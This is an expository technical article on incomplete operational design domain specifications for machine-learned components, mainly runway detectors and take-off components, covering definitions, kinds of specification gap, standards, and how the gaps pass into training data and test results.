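# Incomplete operating-domain specifications for systems with learned components: safety risks and how the gaps show in operation

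## Operating domains, learned components and the terms used to describe them

A runway detector is a program that marks the runway in pictures taken by a camera in an aircraft's nose during landing. Other software then works out the aircraft's position from the runway's outline. The detector is a learned component, which means that its developers fitted its behaviour to example pictures instead of programming it from a specification. They do not expect it to work everywhere, so they write down the conditions they designed it for, called its operational design domain (ODD). Most of the safety work depends on the ODD. The developers collect training pictures to match it, test the detector against it, and have to make sure that the system stays off outside it. If the ODD leaves out a condition that the aircraft later meets, the detector can fail even though no part is broken.

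*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives such a list for a research detector. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, a marked spot 300 metres past the start of the runway. Its descent path must slope at between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and it may stray no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. It may turn (yaw) or roll up to 10 degrees either way, and its pitch must be between −8 and 0 degrees. Cappi and colleagues call these six ranges together the generic landing approach cone. The runway must also have a "piano", the block of painted stripes near its threshold, and nothing may hide any part of the runway. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one runway, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without bad weather.

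Some of these entries reflect the limits of the detector or the image source rather than the needs of flying. An object detector working alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the pilot means to use, so the group limited the task to one runway. They added the daylight rule because Google Earth Studio, which produced most of the pictures, could not render bad weather or a realistic night. The group judged this limit tolerable and wrote it into the ODD. The rule became obsolete when they later added a flight simulator as a second source of pictures. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a new version of the same dataset, changes the ODD further by tightening the approach cone, dividing it into segments and adding airports with several runways.

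### Two definitions of the ODD

The term ODD comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard on levels of driving automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a particular driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed. The definition, as Cappi and colleagues quote it, covers environment, geography, time of day, and traffic and road characteristics that must be present or absent. A motorway feature, for example, may need lane markings and an absence of cyclists. The definition introduces these conditions with "including, but not limited to", so a developer cannot use it to show that a list of conditions is complete. Cappi and colleagues remark that such a list could be infinite, depending on the level of detail, and that engineers usually make it manageable by choosing a subset of the situations a human could handle.

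The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, adapted this wording in the second issue of its concept paper on machine-learning applications (EASA, 2024). The largest change is that EASA applies the term ODD to the learned component inside a larger system, whereas SAE applies it to a driving system or feature. EASA uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions of the whole system. It separates the two because a description that is detailed enough for the system is usually too coarse for choosing training data.

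EASA's definition also includes the distribution of each parameter within its range and the dependencies between parameters. A lateral angle range of −4 to 4 degrees does not show whether most approaches lie near zero or near the edges, so a training set could stay within the range and still get the proportions badly wrong. Dependencies matter because the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, as an aircraft's permitted speed depends on its altitude.

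There is less agreement on how to write all this down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, says developers have no further guidance on these concepts and proposes a tabular language for both levels. Binding rules are in preparation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it put out for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

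### What goes into the list, and who gets which part of it

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort the parameters of an operating domain into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the system, such as temperature, wind, rain, dust and, for a camera, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters describe what the system is doing, such as altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters specify whether the system must work only when intact or also with worn parts, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

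In the runway detector's list, daylight, weather, painted stripes and an unobstructed view are environmental conditions, and the six ranges of the approach cone are operational ones. The list includes no conditions on system health, so a reader cannot tell whether the detector should cope with a scratched lens or a camera that has shifted in its mount.

Engineers start from the operating domain of the whole product and allocate it downwards, much as they do with requirements, so that each layer gets the portion in which it must function properly. Kaakai and colleagues allocate the domain from the system to the subsystem, then to the learned component, and finally to the model. The learned component consists of one or more models and the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and post-processes their outputs. A model is the fitted function inside the component.

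The landing system's domain is specified in degrees and nautical miles, but the detector receives only pixels. Its developers have to work out how each condition appears in an image, and a condition can be lost at any step of this translation. They can calculate the geometry, because standard projection matrices give the runway's position and size in the image from the camera's focal length and the aircraft's position and attitude. Weather is harder to translate, and Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it as ranges of brightness and contrast, with a rationale for each translation. Their own first attempt at a domain for the detector was the infinite set of all images one could see while landing on a very large set of runways, which they call "unexploitable".

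Two layers may have the same domain or different ones. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical take-off component whose written domain runs from a standstill to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The component's domain is now larger than the model's, so at an airfield 500 feet below sea level another part of the component has to detect that the altitude is outside the model's domain and prevent the model from producing an output. A layer's domain can also be deliberately larger than the system's, to leave a margin for robustness.

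Restrictions on a component's operating domain must also be passed up to the system level. When Cappi and colleagues limited their detector to a single runway, they noted that the change must be negotiated with the system's designers. Otherwise a pilot could legitimately use the landing system at an airport the detector was not built for.

### Where a learned component's behaviour comes from

A model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. To train a model to locate runways, for example, developers give it a picture for which they have already marked the runway's position, and the model returns a box. A loss function computes a number that increases with the distance between the box and the mark, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that number. The cycle repeats over thousands of pictures.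 The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this procedure for networks with millions or billions of parameters. It adds that the loss seldom reaches zero, and that even zero loss on the training pictures would guarantee nothing about new ones. The choice of examples defines much of what the model should do, a role that the specification has in ordinary software.

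This procedure does not record where the behaviour stops being valid. A programmer who knows that a calculation fails in fog can add a line of code that withholds the answer in fog, but a trained model contains no such line. It runs the same arithmetic on an image of a snow-covered runway at night as on one of a dry runway at noon. Its output has the same form in both cases, often with a high confidence score even when it is wrong. The National Academies committee considers it impossible to inspect the internals of such networks for gaps in coverage. Coverage is hard even to define, because an image consists of so many pixel values that every image is far from every other. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the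 conditions in the first place.

### Four sets that people easily confuse

Every picture a camera could produce can be thought of as a point on a large sheet of paper, with similar pictures close together. It helps to distinguish four outlines on that sheet.

One outline encloses the operating conditions, meaning the pictures the camera will actually deliver in service, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 uses the term "target operational domain" for these real conditions, and Cappi and colleagues observe that nobody can specify it. Another outline, the written ODD, encloses every picture that complies with the list. Its edges are sharp where the list gives numbers and vague where it uses phrases like "clear daylight".

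The training distribution is the population of pictures that the training set represents, including how often each kind of picture occurs. Pictures like those in the training set are in-distribution, and pictures unlike them are out-of-distribution (OOD). The last outline is the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular model is in fact correct. This outline is probably irregular, and nobody can draw it because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible picture. Retraining on the same pictures can change the scope because it produces a different model.

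These outlines do not necessarily nest. Operating conditions can fall outside the written ODD, the training data may not cover all of the ODD, and a model can be wrong even where it has data. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD, but they say they do this for clarity. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures in the runway dataset, about 64 percent, lay inside the approach cone, and they removed the rest before training. This dataset was built around an explicit ODD, so many others would probably fare worse.

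The model scope does not match the training distribution either. A model can be wrong about a picture similar to those it trained on, which Dario and colleagues call an in-distribution error, and right about one that is very different. A specification gap is another kind of mismatch, between the written ODD and the ODD that safe operation would require. The take-off component has such a gap if its users fly heavy cargo aircraft, which can often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. In that case the written limit was too low, unless the designers meant to exclude such aircraft. Gaps arise in several ways, and many are less obvious than an incorrect number.

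Developers can add a runtime monitor, which tracks inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can reject a prediction. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the written operating conditions, for instance by comparing an aircraft's measured position with the approach cone. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the model is failing. After a rejection, the system needs a fallback, such as handing over to the pilot.

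### Why safety evidence is tied to stated conditions

In many industries the developer of a dangerous system must present a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards keep the risk tolerable. The National Academies committee notes that this works only if the developer defines the operating environments and the system then runs in similar ones. An EASA discussion paper for a regional aviation meeting similarly describes AI assurance as evidence that a system does its job safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

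A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the qualification. Let p be the share of landings that fall inside the written ODD, e₁ the detector's failure rate on those landings, and e₂ its failure rate on the rest. The failure rate in service is then

p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂.

Tests on images that match the ODD can estimate only e₁, the failure rate inside the ODD. In an invented example, the detector fails on one in 100,000 landings inside the ODD and one in ten outside it, and 1 percent of landings fall outside. The failure rate in service is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times the rate the tests suggested. Nearly all the failures occur in the untested conditions outside the ODD.

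If the developers know that p is less than one, they can respond with a monitor or an instruction to pilots. If the list omits a condition, they may well believe that p equals one, and more testing of the same kind will not correct them. EASA defines generalisation as a learning algorithm's ability to produce models that perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. A good score on unfamiliar runways in sunshine is therefore evidence only about unfamiliar runways in sunshine. Ten times as many sunny test pictures would sharpen the estimate of e₁ but leave e₂ unknown.

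## How a written operating domain comes out incomplete

A written ODD can be incomplete in four ways. The people who write it may leave out a parameter altogether, set a range too narrow or too wide, omit a relation between parameters, or fail to record how often each condition occurs. None of these mistakes breaks the component. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a formula from requirements engineering that helps to explain why:

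D, S ⊨ R.

D is the assumptions about the environment, S is the specification of the machine, and R is what people need from the machine in its surroundings. The formula means that if D holds and the machine satisfies S, then R holds. An ODD is a large part of D. If the ODD omits something that matters, the machine can satisfy S while R fails, and an engineer who checks the machine against S will find no fault.

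### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Kaakai and colleagues describe a hypothetical take-off component with only two parameters, speed and altitude, so its domain fits on a flat chart. The largest region on the chart is the flight envelope of the whole aircraft. The component's written domain is at the bottom of that envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model's domain is inside the written domain but starts at 0 feet.

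Kaakai and colleagues draw another region on the chart, the "as-operated" domain, to cover the heavy cargo aircraft that exceed this speed limit. It extends past the "as-specified" domain to Mach 0.5. A cargo aircraft taking off normally at Mach 0.45 is therefore inside the as-operated domain but outside the as-specified one. Such gaps in the specification can come from a mistake in the requirements, poor data collection or lack of knowledge. The group wants developers to study out-of-domain records from service to see whether the limits should move.

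A program can easily find this gap by comparing the aircraft's speed with Mach 0.4, but the gap can still be harmful. If the component withholds its output above that speed, the crew of a heavy aircraft loses the output late in the take-off run.

A range that is too wide causes a different problem. If the developers had kept −1,300 feet as the model's lower limit, the written domain would have covered airfields for which they had hardly any data, and an altitude of −500 feet would have passed every check.

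### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a component can encounter into six categories by where each data point lies relative to a written domain. One category, the corner case, has two types.

| Category | Position relative to the written domain | Example from the take-off component |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior, and correct under the requirements | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet, for the component |
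| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner, with several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet, for the component |
| Infeasible corner case | At a combination of limits that cannot reasonably occur (a type of outlier) | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet, for the model |
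| Inlier | Inside only because of a data-processing error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside only because the list lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, with air temperature unlisted |

The same point can belong to different categories at different layers. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a legitimate extreme for the component but an outlier for the model inside it, so saying that an input is "in the ODD" is ambiguous without specifying the layer.

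Inliers and novelties are the hardest to notice because their values look ordinary. Mach 0.35 at 2,000 feet looks like a normal take-off, so only a second, independent altitude reading would reveal a scaling error in the first. A second reading does not help detect novelties, because every recorded value is correct.

### When a parameter is missing

Novelty data lies inside the ODD as defined by its listed parameters, but would lie outside it if at least one missing parameter were added. Kaakai and colleagues give air temperature as an example. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. Their component has no temperature parameter, and at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet it produces the response appropriate to Mach 0.225. These figures are notional. Absolute temperature would have to rise by about 78 percent for heat alone to lower Mach 0.3 to 0.225,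 and no weather produces such a rise. A smaller rise would have the same kind of effect.

An invented example using take-off weight is more intuitive. Kaakai and colleagues mention take-off weight as something a description of the whole system may include. Suppose the component signals the pilot when to raise the nose, and its developers trained it on aircraft weighing about 50 tonnes, which lift off at Mach 0.20 near sea level. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speed an aircraft needs grows with the square root of its weight. Loaded to 72 tonnes, the same aircraft weighs 44 percent more and needs 20 percent more speed, or Mach 0.24. The component still signals at Mach 0.20, when the aircraft is too slow to fly, even though speed and altitude are well within their limits and the output matches the training records.

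Weight also connects this gap with the one at Mach 0.4. A heavy cargo aircraft shows up as an outlier only when it exceeds that speed. At lower speeds it is novelty data and goes unnoticed. An engineer who studies the outliers might reasonably raise the limit to Mach 0.5 and stop there, which would remove the only visible sign that the list lacks a parameter.

Conversely, Kaakai and colleagues note that some data counts as an outlier only because the description lacks a parameter, and would be nominal if that parameter were added. If weight were added, for example, the developers could allow Mach 0.5 for heavy aircraft and keep 0.4 for light ones.

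The group warns that operational monitoring may be unable to detect novelty, because if anyone could detect it at runtime, the relevant feature would already be on the list. This reasoning seems too strong, because it assumes that developers list everything they can measure. In the invented case, aircraft weight was missing from the component's list even though airlines calculate it before every flight. But a monitor built from the same list would not check the weight either. The group's main remedy is to identify parameters rigorously during design, which puts the burden on the people who draw up the list.

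### When a relation between parameters is missing

An operating domain written as a separate range for each parameter omits the relations between parameters. Ranges for speed and altitude alone form a rectangle on a chart, but Kaakai and colleagues draw take-off domains as irregular pentagons because some combinations of the two do not occur. For example, an aircraft cannot stand still on a runway at 15,000 feet if no runway exists at that altitude. Omitting this relation would only waste some tests on impossible combinations. Such an omission is more serious when two difficult conditions tend to occur together.

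In another invented example, a runway detector meets a low sun on 10 percent of landings and a wet runway on 10 percent. It fails once in 100 landings when both conditions are present, because of the glare, and once in 10,000 otherwise. The two percentages do not determine how often the conditions coincide. If the shares are p and q, the share of landings with both can lie anywhere between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q),

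which here means between 0 and 10 percent. If the conditions never coincide, the detector fails once in 10,000 landings. If they are independent, they coincide on 1 percent of landings and the failure rate is about one in 5,000. If they always coincide, it is about one in 900. All three cases fit the same written ODD.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) addresses this problem for automatic train operation. Engineers often describe an operational design domain (ODD) with an ontology, a structured catalogue of the things that can occur, their properties and the logical relations between them. An ontology can record that one condition rules out another, but not looser tendencies, such as summer being warmer than winter or regional railway lines having more curves than high-speed lines. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how often each condition occurs,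 considered on its own, and describe the dependencies as functions. An algorithm then computes a complete joint distribution. Engineers don't have to maintain large tables of conditional probabilities, but they still have to know that a dependency exists before they can describe it.

### When nobody records how often conditions occur

Frequencies matter even when every parameter, range and relation is right. Wiesbrock shows this with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs, and its supplier has promised a customer 90 percent accuracy in Germany. Two experienced testers each pick 1,000 pictures. The one who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures

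(900 × 95 + 100 × 85) / 1,000 = 94 percent,

and the one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. One would accept the program and the other would reject it, although both tested the same program on the same two kinds of animal. Germany has about four cats to every three dogs, which gives 90.7 percent, so the promise holds by a small margin. Neither tester could have worked this out from a specification that merely lists cats and dogs.

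The failure rate inside the ODD therefore depends on the mixture of conditions as well as on the detector, and testers can estimate it only for the mixture they chose. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly argues that performance targets for a learned component depend on the joint distribution of its inputs and outputs, and that developers need a well-defined and validated ODD to characterise that distribution.

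Wiesbrock also offers a rule for how detailed a list should be. Engineers should keep dividing the ODD into finer classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. This rule is a test for missing parameters. In the weight example, the class "Mach 0.20 near sea level" includes lighter aircraft that the component handles well and heavier ones that it does not, so engineers would have to divide it further by weight. But testers can notice that failures cluster among the heavy aircraft only if they record weights. Wiesbrock concedes that, with realistic resources, engineers can hardly refine the classes systematically. He argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is still better than none, and reports that in his experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than test sets that simply combine the conditions.

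### Assumptions that stay in people's heads

In practice, many people write an ODD, often at different companies. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) asked some of these people how gaps arise. They based their case study at an automotive supplier that develops sensor systems for automated driving, and one of the researchers worked for Veoneer, a Swedish supplier.

The 13 interviewees included managers, system engineers, researchers, safety specialists and function developers, who build individual features such as obstacle detection. Seven worked for suppliers in Sweden and the United States (the paper is inconsistent about whether this was one supplier company or two). Four worked for car manufacturers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. Each interview lasted about an hour. The study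 team sorted the answers into themes, presented them to a focus group of four interviewees, and kept those that a simple majority endorsed.

In the most serious finding, interviewees said that they often have to make assumptions about the operating context, which is legitimate, but that nobody records them as assumptions. A typical assumption is that a measured quantity changes linearly. By the time it reaches the developers, they can no longer tell it from an established fact, and it has become part of D in the formula above without anyone deciding that it belongs there.

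The function developers might catch such errors, but they are too little involved in defining the context. The person who writes the requirements often has no direct contact with the person who implements them, and the two may interpret a phrase like "in good weather conditions" differently. Developers sometimes discover while working that the context has changed, and there is often no feedback loop for asking whether the change is acceptable. The study's participants wanted function developers to be more involved, partly because developers know what the technology can do.

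Interviewees disagreed about where the process begins. One started from a use case, explored its context, and derived the ODD from that. Another started from an initial ODD, looked for use cases that fitted it, and adjusted the two in turn. All accepted the SAE definition in principle, but most considered it incomplete because it left out the state of the vehicle's own sensors and actuators and the behaviour of the driver, who might be drunk or distracted.

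Uncertainty about the context can also make an ODD too small. According to the study, developers who are unsure of the context start with very strict limits and extend them only after proving safety in small steps. This is sensible, but interviewees complained that it made development needlessly long and systems overly cautious. It also guards only against ranges that are too wide, so a strict speed limit does not protect against a weight that nobody has listed.

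The study is small, covers one industry and mostly one supplier, and its focus group consisted of people who had already given interviews. It did not compare any ODD with actual operating conditions, so it cannot show how often an undocumented assumption produced a dangerous gap. Its account of how such gaps can arise inside a company seems credible, especially since the complaints came from people in quite different jobs.

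### Better standards and formal descriptions

All the interviewees wanted more standardisation, and standards bodies have since provided some. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD definition. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) adds practical guidance on using that standard, with more detail on the grammar and further examples. ASAM (2025), an automotive standards organisation, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD format in April 2025. Developers use it to write modular rules that include or exclude conditions, in a form that people and programs can read. OpenODD also supports converting the rules between spreadsheets and other formats and translating them between human languages.

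The argument for a shared taxonomy and format is that many gaps result from poor communication. Two companies can interpret "good weather" differently. If the specification states a rainfall limit instead, both will understand it the same way, and a program can check whether the tests cover it. The taxonomy also serves as a checklist, since an empty row for vehicle load would prompt somebody to ask about weight. The format may also help establish how often conditions occur. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists statistical measurement of exposure to particular conditions among the format's uses.

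Aviation developers have a strong reason to hope that this works. According to Stefani et al. (2026), EASA's guidelines require an applicant to demonstrate the "completeness" of the ODD before a learned component can be certified.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, safety cases, operating procedures, incident reports and people's unspoken expectations, and proposes using foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to gather them. The models would suggest requirements to be tested with formal consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review. This could reveal some unstated assumptions, provided that they left traces in a document. The paper is a research agenda, and it lists how to resolve conflicting requirements among its open questions.

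A formal description can be precise and consistent but still incomplete. A program can verify that every rule uses a defined term and that the tests reach every limit, but it cannot check the rules against a condition that neither the committee nor the developer thought of. The interviews also took place too early to show whether the new standards have reduced the problems people complained about. The standards probably help most with vague terms and badly chosen ranges, and least with a parameter that is new to the whole industry.

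### The view that learning begins where specification ends

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki doubt that completeness is the right goal. Their 2017 paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour fully and then verify each refinement against the specification. A training set cannot satisfy that assumption because it is necessarily incomplete. A specification can cover infinitely many cases, while a training set contains only the examples that someone collected (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018).

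Salay and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and others, also say that some functions, such as recognising pedestrians, may be "inherently unspecifiable". Human categories like "pedestrian" seem to need examples as well as rules. If so, such functions may require machine learning. Bensalem et al. (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, likewise say that one of the two reasons for learning a function is that it cannot be programmed.

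Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, try to define "pedestrian" and fail. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" restores the intended meaning, but the dictionary then defines "person" in terms of "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches a firm base. Any non-mathematical definition has this weakness, but it does more harm here because the word "human" is so far removed from the pixels that the system receives.

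To turn an intention into a written requirement, engineers usually replace the concept with something measurable. In an example from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the system's need to identify pedestrians becomes a rule that no box drawn around a pedestrian may be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. An engineer can test this, but the rule doesn't define who counts as a pedestrian. The guidance calls the difference between implicit intentions and explicit requirements the "semantic gap", and describes even a credible set of requirements for an open environment as very hard to formalise, let alone a complete set.

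Salay and colleagues want complete specifications where the function allows them and partial ones elsewhere. A partial specification might state that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets a program reject any taller detection. Delseny and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the specification, so it must also be correct and complete. They also require developers to restrict the use of a model whose ODD is unavailable or not fully known.

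Salay and colleagues argue that the function, meaning what counts as a pedestrian, is unspecifiable. Their argument has less force for the ODD, which lists conditions such as the hour, the weather and the type of road. People can describe many of these without knowing how to define a human being. Dario and colleagues accept that engineers can specify operating conditions for a whole system through variables like position, speed and weather, but they find that the limits at system level do not always match the limits that matter in the data. An ODD also inherits the problem of specifying the function whenever a condition refers to something the component has to recognise. For example, a rule that excludes roads with pedestrians depends on a definition of "pedestrian".

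### The domain that the network has learned

In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that even a very good human-written domain would be the wrong kind of description. They say conventional engineering can rely on written conditions for two reasons. First, engineers can build a part to work within a stated temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. Second, the human operator understands the environment in much the same way as the designers and can act when the written conditions no longer hold. They argue that neither reason applies to an autonomous system with learned components.

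A network processes arrays of numbers and has no concept of fog, dusk or a street, so the inputs it handles well need not form groups that a person would recognise. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. No ordinary ODD would list painted walls that resemble buses, and nobody would think of such a wall as a difficult driving condition. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain is hard for a network because it is hard for people.

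They conclude from this that making the written domain stricter, testing more edge cases and collecting more data will "at best" close a few more gaps, perhaps at disproportionate cost. The effort may also create false confidence, since everyone can see how much work went into the list. This directly challenges the hope that better standards will complete the ODD.

Their alternative is to start with the human-written domain, use it to design and train the model, and then examine the finished model to find where it actually works. In the terms used here, they want to approximate the model scope. Safety engineers would study the gaps between that scope and the written domain and look for ways to protect against them elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe enough risk and they had no more effective way to address it. The refined description would also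 help them build better monitors.

Ryan and McDermid acknowledge three obstacles to their approach. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into statements about the world that a safety engineer can use. Engineers would need to decide whether a momentary departure from the model's domain is tolerable. Each retraining could change the domain and force them to revise the safety measures built around it. The paper reports no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid write that they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

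Their proposal would probably help more with some components than with others. A camera image of a painted wall contains the feature that misleads the detector, so an engineer who varies enough images has a chance of finding it. The take-off component in the weight example receives only speed and altitude, so however thoroughly an engineer tests it, its output at Mach 0.20 will be the same for a 50-tonne aircraft as for a 72-tonne one. The engineer could learn that the output should have been different only from someone who knows about aircraft or from a record of a take-off that went wrong.

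## How a gap passes from the specification into training data and the model

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers examine the finished model and work back to its domain. Most developers instead start from a written list of operating conditions and move on to the data, the model and the tests, checking each step against the one before. If the list lacks a condition, every check can still pass.

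### From a written condition to a test score

Suppose a landing system has to work in anything from mist to bright sun. The developers of its runway detector translate this into ranges of brightness and contrast. They also specify how often each value should occur. This may depend on the airport because, as Cappi and colleagues note, Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. The developers use these data quality requirements to choose a source of pictures. They then collect and label the pictures and divide them into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model during development, and a test set that they hold back for the final measurement.

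A dataset can meet the completeness and representativeness requirements even if the ODD itself lacks something important, because both are judged against the ODD. In the definitions Cappi and colleagues use, a dataset is complete to the extent that it covers the ODD, and representative if it covers the full range of every ODD parameter and matches the distribution specified for each. EASA similarly requires applicants to confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). The specified distribution may also be wrong, because developers can only estimate real operating conditions from limited and possibly biased observations, as *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) points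 out.

The runway detector's ODD has no entry for the state of the camera, so no data requirement mentions dirt or poor focus. The training pictures come from Google Earth Studio, which has no physical lens, so they show no lens faults. The developers test the model on more pictures from the same source, so its score is the same whether or not it can cope with a blurred picture. Cappi and colleagues describe a further check in which engineers trace the ODD to the data and the data back to the ODD, partly to eliminate "undesirable data". Engineers who applied this check strictly might delete a blurred picture that had slipped in, because it matches no ODD entry.

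Blur affects this kind of detector. In a study of runtime monitors, Dario and colleagues artificially degraded 2,212 test pictures. They counted a picture as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or added a false one. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20 percent of the original pictures and 62 percent of the same pictures with the strongest defocus blur. The strongest fog, which the ODD excludes as bad weather, raised the error rate only to 29 percent. These results show that a detector can have a large weakness in a condition that nobody listed. They don't prove that blur is a worse problem than fog, because the artificial versions have no common scale of strength.

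An ordinary shortage of data is easier to find than one caused by a gap in the specification. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a dataset without night-time pictures for a system meant to operate at night. Comparing the dataset with the ODD will reveal that shortage, but it won't reveal a lack of pictures taken through a dirty lens, because the ODD doesn't list that condition. Training can also go wrong when the data are adequate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a model whose developers chose the settings with the best overall training score, although the model had failed to learn one particular traffic sign.

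Comparing the training set with the test set may not reveal a gap either. Cappi and colleagues assumed that their test set faithfully represented the ODD and compared the training set with it. The two sets matched well in how much of the image the runway filled. But the dataset had few images in which the runway appeared large, as it does shortly before touchdown, and they warned that this might bias the training.

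*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes 103 pictures from videos of actual landings. The runway tended to lie further towards the bottom right in these pictures, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpits.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nobody can specify an ODD in arbitrary detail, so developers should record in varied real situations and let unspecified details enter at random. Test tracks and simulators are less suitable for this. Random recordings seldom capture rare conditions, however, and the world changes after they are made. Developers did not foresee electric scooters, for example, and many detection datasets lack them. Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

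### What the check of the runway dataset shows

Only about 64 percent of the 12,212 training pictures in LARD lay inside the approach cone, even though LARD defined the cone first and generated the pictures from it. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest.

The cause is probably mundane. Ducoffe and colleagues generated aircraft positions by taking the centre of each range and adding Gaussian noise, a random offset that is usually small but has no upper limit. Some offsets would therefore have gone beyond the range. A picture is inside the cone only if all six of its values are within their ranges, so modest overshoots add up. If each value were within its range 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, the share of pictures inside the cone would be

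0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65.

The equal shares are an assumption, but they show that no single parameter has to be badly wrong. Ducoffe and colleagues had plotted the positions and found that they spanned the whole cone. That finding is compatible with the later count, since a dataset can span the cone and also include positions outside it.

The check covered only the six ranges of the cone. The dataset does not record the weather or lighting in each picture, so Dario and colleagues could not test those entries the same way. Their result shows that a dataset can differ considerably from the ODD it was based on, even when the same research programme produced both.

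The low share of pictures inside the cone does not show that the dataset was unsafe. Extra pictures outside the ODD do not reduce the coverage inside it, and being outside the cone was a poor predictor of error. Based on the rates that Dario and colleagues report, their detector was wrong on about 22 percent of the test pictures outside the cone and about 20 percent of those inside, a difference small enough to be chance. Many of the outside pictures probably lie just beyond a limit and look much like the ones within it. A high share of pictures inside the cone would not have proved the dataset safe either, because they could all be crowded into one part of it.

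### Training and testing beyond the boundary

Removing the surplus pictures may even have a drawback. *LARD 2.0* compares a detector trained up to the boundary of the ODD with one trained beyond it. The new dataset labels each runway in a picture according to the aircraft's position. A runway is "In ODD" if the aircraft is within the runway's approach cone, and "Extended ODD" if at least one value exceeds its permitted limit but stays within twice that limit.

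The research group trained two YOLOv8 detectors with the same settings. One was trained to mark only In ODD runways, and the other to mark both kinds. The group reserved about half of the airports for testing, so neither detector had trained on the test runways.

| Result on the test set | Trained on In ODD runways only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 53,610 In ODD runways | 0.967 | 0.870 |
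| Score on all 61,788 runways | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Extended ODD runways found, out of 8,178 | 4,632 (57%) | 7,808 (95%) |

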